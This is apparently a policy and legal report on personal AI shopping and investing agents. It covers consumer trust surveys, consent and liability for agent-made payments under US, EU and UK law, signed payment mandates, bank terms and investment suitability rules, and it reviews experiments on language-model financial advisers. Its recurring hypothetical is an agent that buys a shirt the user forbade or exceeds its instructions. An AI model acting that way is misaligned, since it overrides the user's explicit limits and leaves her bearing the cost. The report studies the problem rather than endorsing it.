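People who already use AI are more willing to hand over control. Wheeler and colleagues found that those who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. In *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, Webster (2026) reports that experience with AI helps predict who will hand over control first. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people for Britain's financial regulator, found that 18% of AI users would give an AI real-time access to their bank data, compared with 13% of all respondents. All three surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether experience makes people more trusting or trusting people are quicker to try AI.

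Some of the extra confidence also rests on the mistaken belief that there is a formal route to complain about a chatbot's bad advice. When the FCA asked what people could do if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice, 41% of those who used AI for their finances thought such a route existed, about twice the share among the public. Among regular AI users, those who trusted AI to avoid misleading them or to admit when it didn't know something were more than twice as likely as the others to say they would use an autonomous financial agent. If these people lose money and find that nobody will refund it, they may become much less willing to use one.

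Bad experiences seem to make people more careful. In the data-sharing experiment, the assistant sometimes asked for information it didn't need. For those requests, 26% of people never chose "always share", compared with 17% for the other requests. An agent that buys the wrong thing early on may therefore lose some of its permissions.

Even a useful payment technology can take a long time to catch on. According to Forrester, Apple Pay took more than a decade to reach the point where one in four online Americans had used it in the previous three months. It only changed how people paid, and they still chose every purchase themselves.

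A person's answers can also change within minutes. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said what they would want in examples of each kind of action. Rule-writers later received 56 requests of kinds they had first answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of them. Seeing the actual request may have changed their minds, or they may have found agreeing easier than refusing. None of these studies followed the same people over months of real purchases, so they can't show whether people's limits become stable.

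Until someone does, an agent should treat a user's line as provisional and let her move it in small steps. Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after she has approved the same coffee six times, it could ask whether to reorder that coffee automatically at up to £6 a bag. If she says no, it should keep asking before each order, even if it is sure she will approve the next one.

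## Payments: what counts as consent to a purchase the agent chose

Even if a user has told her agent exactly what it may buy, the shop and the bank usually can't see her instructions. In the earlier example, where she told her agent to find a shirt but not buy it, the shop has an order from her account, the agent's developer has her instruction, and the payment service has a charge. Luitel points out that all three records may be accurate, yet none links the charge to the task. If she disputes the charge, the result depends on which of her actions the law treats as consent, which varies by country and even by type of card.

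### From instruction to charge

Suppose the shirt costs $28, and three weeks earlier the user linked the agent to a shop account that holds her debit card details. The purchase then goes like this:

| Step | What the user does | Why it matters for consent |
|---|---|---|
| She links the shop account | Approves access | Her bank may treat this as permission for later payments |
| She asks for a shirt under $30 | Forbids a purchase | Only the developer has this instruction |
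| The agent orders a shirt | Nothing | Contract law decides whether the order binds her |
| The checkout adds a trial membership | Nothing | Consumer law requires her agreement to the recurring charge |
| The shop charges her card | Nothing in the US, but often approves the payment in Europe | The bank checks that the payment is genuine |
| She disputes the charge | Objects | The bank decides whether the payment was unauthorised |

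A standing instruction such as "keep me stocked" would give the agent some permission to buy in the second step, but the shop couldn't read that instruction either.

### United States: who gave the agent access

Regulation E sets the federal rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. It defines an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. If a thief uses her card, she loses at most $50 as long as she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. Her liability can rise to $500 if she takes longer, and further if she doesn't report the charges within 60 days of the bank sending her statement.

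The shirt seems to fit this definition, at least if she sends it back, because she had forbidden the purchase. But the definition excludes transfers made by a person she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds the authority she gave. For example, if she lends her brother her debit card for a $30 shirt and he buys a $900 coat, she can't recover the $900 from the bank under this rule.

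CBA, the trade body for American consumer banks, warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the American banks' new terms, no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to.

The user could argue that software is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. The bank can reply that the agent is only her tool, so she started the transfer herself, or that the person is the company behind the agent, and she gave that company access. She may do better to argue that she gave the agent a login to a shop, not to her bank account, though the saved card blurs that distinction.

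Telling the agent not to buy is different from telling the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo's new terms hold a customer responsible until the bank has received notice. They also require her to withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof that she has done so and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson for the bank said that customers can give and withdraw access outside its systems, so it can't always see when they do.

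A credit card gives her somewhat different rights. Under Regulation Z, she owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and linking the shop account may have created that authority. She can also dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, which would help her if the shop sent the wrong shirt, but probably not if it sent what the agent ordered.

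Contract law determines whether she owes the shop anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the terms. The order is therefore not invalid just because no human clicked to place it.

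The act does let people undo some mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other party's electronic agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual", and here the user's own agent made it. Even if a court treated that error as the user's, the shop could point out that its checkout had an order review page from which the agent could have gone back, although the user never saw it.

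### Recurring charges

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires more than a valid order for recurring charges. A company that treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying must first disclose the terms clearly, obtain her "express informed consent" before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

In the largest case under the act, customers did the clicking themselves. The Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of using confusing screens to enrol customers in Prime, its paid membership, without proper consent, and of making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime.

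If a customer's click doesn't prove informed consent, an agent's click is even weaker evidence of it. Suppose the shirt shop offers a free trial of a $15-a-month delivery membership, and the agent accepts because shipping is then free. The terms were on the page, but only the agent read them. The shop could argue that informing her agent was enough. That might work if she had authorised the agent to take out memberships, but she only asked it to find a shirt. The shop may also not know that an agent is clicking, which makes the shop harder to blame for failing to inform her.

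### Europe and Britain: the amount and the payee

European law depends more directly on whether the payer agreed to the payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. A record that someone used the payer's card doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

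If the bank's terms treat an agent's request as the customer's own, the bank can still argue that she agreed to give consent this way. She can reply that she had forbidden the purchase and so did not consent to it.

For most online payments, the bank also has to use strong customer authentication. The customer proves who she is with at least two of something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as her fingerprint). Her approval works only for a particular amount and payee. If she approves £25 to a shirt shop, the approval fails if the agent then switches to a £28 shirt, but still works if it switches to a different £25 shirt from the same shop. She would therefore have learned from the authentication request that the agent was buying a shirt she hadn't asked it to buy, but not whether it had chosen the right one.

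A user who is asleep or on a plane can't approve a payment with her fingerprint, but the rules let banks skip this check for some payments. In the EU, for example, a bank may skip it for online payments of up to €30 each, until the customer has made five such payments or spent €100 in total since her last check. An agent could use this exception for small repeat purchases, such as toothpaste, for a few months. A shop can also take later payments under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start, as many subscription services do.

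When the shop starts a payment, PSD2 gives the customer eight weeks to ask for a refund if she didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected from her past spending, her contract and the circumstances. If her "keep me stocked" orders normally cost £20 and one costs £140, her purchase history supports her claim. The law thus uses an inference about her expectations to undo a payment, which is safer than using one to approve it.

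The EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the equivalent British rules require a buyer's separate agreement to pay for extras, so a shop can't treat her failure to untick a box as agreement. If it charges her anyway, she can get the money back. This protection should matter more when an agent does the shopping, since agents tend to accept whatever the shop has preselected. The rule doesn't cover a box that the agent ticks itself, since the shop can then say that the agent actively chose the extra on her behalf.

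For a shirt, the simplest remedy may be to cancel the purchase, whether or not the user consented to it. Buyers in the EU and Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The user wouldn't need to prove what she told the agent unless it had bought something the right to cancel doesn't cover, such as a hotel booking for particular dates. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

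The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable regulation. The European Commission proposed both in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on them in November 2025. PSD2's consent rules still apply, because companies have more than a year to prepare for the new ones. The main changes for consumers concern fraud, such as refunds for people tricked by someone posing as their bank, so the reform is unlikely to settle what happens when an agent misreads what its user wants and no fraud is involved.

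### Signed records of what the user wanted

Technical standards could help by carrying the user's instruction to the shop and the bank. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed records of what someone has approved. Anyone checking the signature can tell whose key signed the record and whether it has changed since.

When the user is present, the agent finds a shirt and the shop signs a description of the order, including the item and the price. The user reviews and signs this description on her own device, which creates a cart mandate. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

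If the user won't be present for the purchase, she signs an intent mandate in advance, for example to buy a white cotton shirt for under $30 this week. In the first version of AP2, this mandate could also name acceptable shops or products, require that the item be refundable, and set an expiry date. The agent drafts a description of what she wants in ordinary language, and she confirms it. When the agent finds a suitable shirt, it can place the order without asking her again, unless the mandate requires her to confirm it.

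Suppose the agent buys her a $29 shirt under this mandate. The signed record would answer some questions but not others:

| Subject | What she approved | What the agent still had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Anything under $30 | Whether she would pay $29 for a shirt that usually costs $15 |
| Time | A purchase this week | Whether she still wants it after her job interview is cancelled |
| Returns | Refundable items only | Whether she would accept paying $8 to send it back |
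| Product | A white cotton shirt | Whether a slim fit would suit her |

The agent writes the description that the user signs, so the description is itself partly an inference. If the user asked for "something smart for Friday" and signed "a white cotton shirt", her signature proves that she approved the agent's interpretation, but not that she noticed how much it had narrowed her request. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had just answered an assistant's questions checked its replies less carefully, so she may well have missed the change.

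The user told the agent not to buy the shirt, and she signed no mandate for it. A shop that required a mandate would have refused the order, but one that accepts a saved card and a valid login would not. Luitel therefore argues that someone has to check the user's limits at the time of payment. Under Luitel's proposal, the user would first approve limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". Each company's records would include a reference number for the task, and the user would get a plain receipt if the shop blocked the order. The developer would also keep her original words so that investigators could compare them with the limits.

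AP2 meets some of these requirements. Luitel notes that it can record the user's limits and the information each participant received, but that it doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

Card networks can check limits themselves, because the payment passes through them. Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a digital token for the user's chosen agent. The user sets spending limits and conditions, and Visa receives information about the purchase that helps it apply them and settle disputes. AP2 is an open standard meant to work with many kinds of payment, while Visa's scheme covers its own network, where the company checking the limits can also decline the charge. Neither scheme can check whether the user would like the item the agent chose, such as a shirt that falls within her limits.

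A mandate can also become outdated, because the user's wishes can change while the agent keeps working. An expiry date limits how long the agent can rely on it.

### New guidance and a Senate bill

The four regulators in the DRCF cover competition and consumer protection, finance, personal data and communications. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and what each regulator is doing about them. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter includes what they expect of companies launching these products. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week after the letter, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026)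 set out expectations for financial services.

These documents don't change who pays for a mistaken purchase. The most relevant rules for a shopping agent may be the ones the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. Its 2026 guidance on consumer law and AI agents treats a business as responsible for what its agent does, much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a shirt is returnable, the shop can't blame the software. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. But the guidance is easier to apply to a shop's own agent than to one that buys the shirt on the customer's behalf.

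The American AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, deals directly with the buyer's agent. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would let people appoint a "custodial user agent", which DLA Piper (2026) describes as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for her. A summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) includes a duty of loyalty to the user. Biometric Update reports that the draft would bar a company from selling her data or using it for advertising, and that neither the company's terms of service nor her consent could waive these duties. This would stop a developer from hiding permission to favour its partners in a contract.

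According to Luitel, the bill as introduced requires the user's authorisation to be documented, limited and revocable, and generally requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify that authorisation. But it doesn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records. The agency's early work won't address this soon, because it starts with agents that operate inside organisations.

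The bill also leaves room for disputes about vague instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. Even a complete set of records, including her exact words, would not prove what she meant by "good".

### Who should pay for a misreading

American law doesn't hold software responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so the loss from an agent's mistake falls on the user, her bank, the shop or the developer.

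Several American banks have tried to place responsibility for an agent's purchases on the user. Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Colliander reports that this applies even when the agent exceeds its instructions. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms in October, and Citi's new terms make customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent. However, the banks can't contract out of Regulation E, and both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. A customer has a much better claim if a hacker steals her details from her agent than if the agent misreads what she wants, because she never gave the hacker access.

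The banks' strongest argument is that they often can't see what the customer told her agent. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that large American banks restrict outside agents, letting them view accounts but not move money on their own. But the banks also have commercial reasons to keep rivals out. Colliander notes that they are building their own agents, that Citi's new terms don't apply to Citi's agents, and that outside agents might move customers' savings to banks that pay more interest. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.

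Shops can reply that they received a valid order and sent the right goods. They still have reason to worry about disputes, because under card network rules they often bear the loss when a customer successfully challenges an online payment she did not authenticate. Some shops also want to control which agents can use their sites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its shopping agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user. But a developer that relies on a user's permission to enter a shop should arguably also respect the limits she put on that permission.

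Developers generally try to limit their liability. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers, for example, capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous year, whichever was greater. A developer can fairly object that users give vague instructions and sometimes regret purchases they requested, but that objection doesn't apply when an agent buys a shirt the user told it not to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

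Consumer groups have concentrated on loyalty and refunds. Consumer Reports has worked with Stanford researchers on agents that owe their users a duty of loyalty. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to extend refund rights to people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. That campaign concerns scams, but it rests on the view that a payment can pass every technical check even if the customer didn't really mean to make it. For now, a customer's protection may depend on her credit card. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by an AI, and recommends giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance.

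Who pays for an agent's mistakes also affects how often it asks. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of requests and each mistake wastes the full price. Buying without asking then loses an average of 60 cents on a $30 shirt and $18 on a $900 hotel booking. If the user bears those losses, the developer saves little by having the agent ask and may lose a sale. If the developer bears them, and each question costs it a dollar in abandoned purchases, it has reason to have the agent ask about the hotel but buy the shirt without asking, provided the user has authorised the agent to buy shirts.

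But if a developer can pass the loss back to the user whenever she taps "yes", it has reason to make her confirm every purchase, even toothpaste. A liability rule would therefore have to consider what she saw before she tapped. If the screen showed "$900 for two nights, no refunds", the developer could fairly say that she accepted the price. If the screen showed only "Confirm your hotel?", the developer should still have to pay for the agent's misreading of what she wanted.

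## Investments: the duty to know the client before advising

When an agent buys the wrong shirt, the law mostly decides afterwards who pays, but investment law also imposes a duty beforehand. Before a firm recommends an investment to a customer, or chooses one for her, it must learn enough about her to judge whether the investment suits her. Lawyers call this a suitability assessment, and the customer's approval doesn't replace it. If she needs her £5,000 for a deposit in March, a recommendation to put it in shares is unsuitable even if she taps "yes".

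### Advice, management and execution-only trading

The duty depends on who chooses the investment. In the EU, Article 25 of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) treats services differently, and Britain kept the same divisions after it left:

| Service | What the firm does with the £5,000 | What it must know about her |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a fund and lets her decide | Her knowledge and experience, her finances and her aims |
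| Portfolio management | Chooses a fund and buys it | The same |
| Trading in complex products | Carries out her order | Her knowledge and experience |
| Execution-only trading in simple products | Carries out her order | Nothing |

For a complex product, the firm asks whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If she doesn't answer, or the product seems inappropriate for her, the firm must warn her but can then carry out the order. In execution-only trading, it only has to tell her that it isn't making this check. Most index funds and listed shares count as simple, so she could put all £5,000 into one of them without answering any questions about her life.

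An execution-only trade has to be the customer's own idea. According to the directive's preamble, it isn't if the customer is responding to a personalised message from the firm that promotes a particular investment. If a broker's AI agent notices a customer's money and writes, "Shall I put this in the index fund?", the broker can't treat her "yes" as an execution-only order, and the message may well count as advice.

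American law makes a similar distinction, based on whether the broker has made a "recommendation". A customer who types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" has chosen the investment herself, so the broker has no suitability duty. The more closely a broker's suggestion is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. An agent told to "put my spare £5,000 to work" has to choose the investment itself, which looks much more like managing the user's money than carrying out an order.

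### The American rules

Rule 2111 of FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, lists what makes up a customer's investment profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, risk tolerance, and anything else she discloses. The broker must use reasonable diligence to "obtain and analyze" each of these unless it records a specific reason why that item is irrelevant. It may recommend an investment only if it has enough information to reasonably believe the investment suits her.

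Since June 2020, however, the rule has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. That regulation covers brokers' recommendations to individuals investing for personal or family purposes, so it would cover this user. It uses the same list of facts but sets a higher standard. After considering the costs, the broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in the user's best interest, and must not put its own interests ahead of hers. A series of recommended trades must not be excessive, even if each trade looks reasonable alone, which matters for an agent that can trade every morning.

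The broker must also keep a record of the information it collects from her. If she refuses to provide some information, the broker can leave it out of the record without violating the SEC's record-keeping rule. But the broker still needs a reasonable basis for any recommendation, so her refusal may leave it unable to make one.

American robo-advisers, which manage portfolios automatically, usually register as investment advisers instead of brokers. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the SEC interprets to include a reasonable inquiry into a client's finances, experience and goals. Many also rely on the SEC's Rule 3a-4, which lets them run similar portfolios for many clients without registering as a fund. One condition is that they obtain information about finances and objectives from each client at the start and contact the client at least once a year to find out whether anything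 has changed.

### The European and British rules

Article 25(2) of MiFID II requires an adviser or portfolio manager to obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, this information includes, where relevant, her regular income, assets and commitments, the purpose of the investment and how long she wants to hold it.

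Three further provisions matter for an AI adviser. Under Article 54(1), using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment. Article 54(7) requires the firm to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, such as asking questions that clients are likely to understand and checking for obvious inaccuracies. Article 54(8) prohibits a firm from recommending anything if it has not obtained the required information.

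The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says in its guidelines, which have applied in their current form since October 2023, that firms shouldn't rely too heavily on clients' assessments of themselves. Instead of asking a client whether she feels comfortable with risk, for example, a firm could ask what loss she would accept over a given period. An online questionnaire should explain difficult terms and alert her when her answers conflict. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to revise the law on retail investing, but firms still work under these provisions.

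Britain has nearly the same requirements in chapter 9A of the FCA's conduct of business rules (COBS). Chapter 9, which covers some business outside MiFID, including much pension advice, is even plainer about missing information. Under COBS 9.2.6, a firm that lacks the information it needs must not make a personal recommendation or decide to trade for the client. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which also applies to execution-only brokers, adds that firms must avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and must support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

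### Whether a firm may infer the answers

None of these provisions mentions inference, so whether they allow it depends on their verbs. MiFID II requires a firm to "ask" about knowledge and experience before it sells a complex product, but to "obtain" the information it needs before it gives advice. The verbs probably differ because "obtain" is stricter. A firm that sells a complex product can ask, get no answer, warn the client and continue, whereas an adviser that gets no answer has to stop. A firm could argue that "obtain" also allows inference, for example from a bank account the client has linked, but that explains the difference less well.

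The delegated regulation is more specific. Under Article 54(2), firms must obtain the information "from clients", and Article 54(5) refers to how long the client "wishes" to hold the investment. A bank statement can show what she has done with her money, but not what she wishes to do with it. The three facts that matter most for the £5,000 therefore need different treatment:

| Fact | What an agent could find in her records | What she would have to supply |
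|---|---|---|
| Capacity for loss | Income, savings and regular bills | Accounts elsewhere, private debts and plans to support a relative |
| Time horizon | Emails to a mortgage broker | When she intends to use the money |
| Risk tolerance | Past trades, and whether she sold after a fall | How much she is willing to lose |

On the most natural reading of the European and British rules, a firm may work out much of a client's capacity for loss from records she shares, as long as it checks that they are complete. It may not rely on inference alone for her time horizon or risk tolerance, though it can use her behaviour to test her answers. Under Article 55, it can rely on what she tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is clearly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. An agent that has read her emails to a mortgage broker ought to notice the possible conflict if she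 then says she won't need the money for ten years, and should ask her about it.

Every firm also infers something from the client's answers. If a client says she could accept losing £1,000, the firm still has to decide whether that makes her "cautious" or "balanced". The rules allow this, but the firm is responsible for making sure its scoring works.

American law leaves more room for inference. The "reasonable diligence" standard doesn't specify where a broker must get its information, so a broker might use several years of trades as evidence of risk tolerance. But under FINRA's guidance, asking the customer is normally enough, and the broker can rely on the answers unless there are warning signs, such as the broker's questions being confusing. A broker that skipped an easy question and guessed wrong would struggle to show diligence.

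### Targeted support

Full advice is expensive, and the FCA's Financial Lives survey found that only about 9% of British adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024. Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have been able to offer a more limited service called targeted support. A firm defines a group of customers with similar circumstances, designs a suggestion for the group, and offers it to people who fit. It must make clear that the suggestion isn't based on a full assessment of the individual.

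Suppose a bank defines a group of customers who have an emergency fund, no expensive debts and at least £3,000 that they won't need for five years. It might suggest that they consider a diversified fund. The bank could find most of these facts in its own records, but not whether a customer will need the money within five years. It could find that out by asking one question, the same one that was worth £160 in the earlier calculation.

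Targeted support is thus a legal form of group inference. A suggestion that suits a group may not suit a particular member, which is the weakness Zhong and colleagues found in language models. The customer is protected by knowing that she is getting a group suggestion and by deciding for herself whether to follow it. Targeted support would not cover an agent that matched her to the group and then bought the fund without asking. The firm would then be managing her money and would need a full suitability assessment.

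### The £5,000 at a robo-adviser

Suppose the user opens an account with an authorised British robo-adviser and gives it access to her bank data. The robo-adviser can see the £5,000, her salary and her rent, and can work out how many months she could live on her other savings. It then has to find out what the money is for, when she will need it, how much she could bear to lose and whether she understands that shares can fall.

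If the client says she is buying a flat in the spring, shares are unsuitable, however much she enjoys risk. If she says she won't need the money for ten years, has an emergency fund and would accept a large temporary loss, a share fund could be suitable. If she closes the app without answering, the robo-adviser must leave the money where it is.

An advisory service must also give her a suitability report, normally before she invests, explaining how the recommendation meets her objectives and circumstances. If the firm had recorded "ten years" when she meant "ten months", she could see the error in the report. If the firm gets it wrong, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

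### The £5,000 and a general assistant

A general-purpose assistant may not be a regulated service. In Britain, a company needs FCA authorisation to give investment advice or manage investments as a business. Explaining how shares differ from savings accounts doesn't require authorisation. But recommending a particular fund can be regulated advice, and choosing and buying one at the assistant's own discretion looks like portfolio management. If the developer needed authorisation and didn't have it, the Financial Services and Markets Act may let the user cancel the agreement and recover her money and compensation for her loss.

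The assistant could also choose the fund and send the order to a regulated broker, which would receive what looks like an ordinary execution-only order from a customer. The broker wouldn't assess suitability because it gave no advice, and the developer wouldn't because it regards its assistant as a tool. Nobody would have asked her about the flat, although an adviser making the same choice would have had to ask.

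In November the FCA addressed part of this problem on its page about agentic AI. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale. Activities that may need authorisation include financial advice, financial promotions, payment services and credit broking. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others only after they gain new functions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) adds that calling a company a technology provider doesn't exempt it, and that the FCA has said it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

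The regulator also expects financial firms to prepare for customers who use AI agents. According to Albu, firms should have ways to recognise an agent, to check what the customer has agreed to and how much she lets the agent do, and to help her if something goes wrong. A broker that followed this would know that software had placed the order, but not necessarily whether the customer or the software had chosen the fund.

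Albu notes that the FCA finds the legal boundary harder to apply when a language model uses personal context. The more an assistant learns about a user's plans, the better its suggestion is likely to be, but the more the suggestion resembles regulated advice. A developer that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to make its assistant ask fewer questions. The FCA's demand for clear disclaimers about the limits of AI advice, backed by safeguards in the product, only partly addresses this, because a disclaimer gives the assistant no information about when the user needs her money.

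### The Mills Review and the FCA's examples

The November page followed the Mills Review, a longer study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, led the review, which came after MPs had criticised regulators over AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that investment companies broadly welcomed it, especially the parts on using AI to make advice cheaper or to offer other kinds of guidance. Firms that hope to sell those services have an interest in the idea, as do the many people who can't afford an adviser.

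By October the FCA was working six of the review's recommendations into its existing programmes and planning to test how firms use AI (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). On 19 October it published examples of good and poor practice. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year because firms struggled to tell how existing rules applied to new uses of AI.

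The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is guidance on existing rules and creates no new ones for AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. LawFuel expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. At the end of November, O’Hanlon reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) that the regulator also wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

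Under the FCA's approach, an AI adviser has to meet the same suitability standard as a human one. Several experiments suggest that language models don't yet meet it reliably.

### How well models question a client

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could find out what a client wanted, and whether clients noticed when it failed. They recruited 64 people at a university and had usable data from 60. Each person read a short story about an investor and played that investor in a conversation with the adviser, which asked questions until it judged that it knew enough. This typically took about five minutes. The researchers then checked how many of the investor's three main preferences it had recorded correctly:

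| Investor in the story | Human expert | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, interested in healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants regular income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the AI advisers learned almost nothing useful about the risk-taking investor. Some participants caused errors by confusing terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. In other cases the model recorded preferences the participant had not expressed, most often when the participant was unsure or gave contradictory answers. For example, an investor might want companies that sell non-essential goods but also companies whose sales don't depend on the economy. A good adviser would point out the conflict and ask which preference mattered more.

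Participants next discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them as investments. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average was 0.11 with an adviser that knew nothing about the investor and 0.31 with one that used the preferences it had recorded. With the second adviser, the average was 0.48 if it had recorded most of the preferences correctly and −0.23 if it hadn't, so people with a badly informed adviser tended toward the reverse of the expert's order.

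The negative figure comes from the participants whose preferences the adviser recorded badly, who numbered only about seven of the 29 in this part of the study, judging by the averages. A negative effect is still plausible, because an adviser that confidently explains how well a company fits the wrong aims could do more damage than one that only describes the company.

Participants rated the personalised adviser better than the uninformed one at providing information, but there was no significant difference in how much they trusted it, how satisfied they were or how well they thought it understood them. In a second part of the study, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.5 compared with 4.9 out of 7). Yet their rankings agreed less with the expert's when they used the extroverted adviser (0.12 compared with 0.26). The study had so few participants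 that this gap in agreement could be due to chance.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model now far behind the best, so an adviser built on a current model would probably record preferences more accurately. But clients wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting its mistakes. Real clients would know their own plans better than participants knew a character's, but many would understand the investments no better. A firm therefore can't treat a client's satisfaction as evidence that it assessed her correctly.

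### When a model has the facts but uses only one

An adviser that has collected every fact about a client still might not use them. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles, with details such as age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance and time horizon. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the allocations from the client's details, and measured how much the predictions depended on each detail.

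They summarised the result as a concentration score:

FC = Σ s²

Here s is each detail's share of the total influence. If ten details mattered equally, the score would be 0.1, and if only one mattered, it would be 1. For the proportion that GPT-4o put into shares, the score was 0.78, almost all of it because of risk tolerance. The GPT-5.4 models used more of the profile, but risk tolerance still had the most influence on how much they put into shares:

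| Model | Influence of risk tolerance | With compulsory web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

Ross and Lo argue that relying only on a client's stated willingness to take risks fails the suitability standard. An adviser must also consider her capacity for risk, which depends on her resources, her time horizon and how soon she needs cash. A model that recommends shares because a client says "I'm happy to take risks" follows her stated preference but may overlook that she needs the money for a deposit on a flat.

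Web search was a poor remedy. It made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. The models almost never searched unless the researchers made them.

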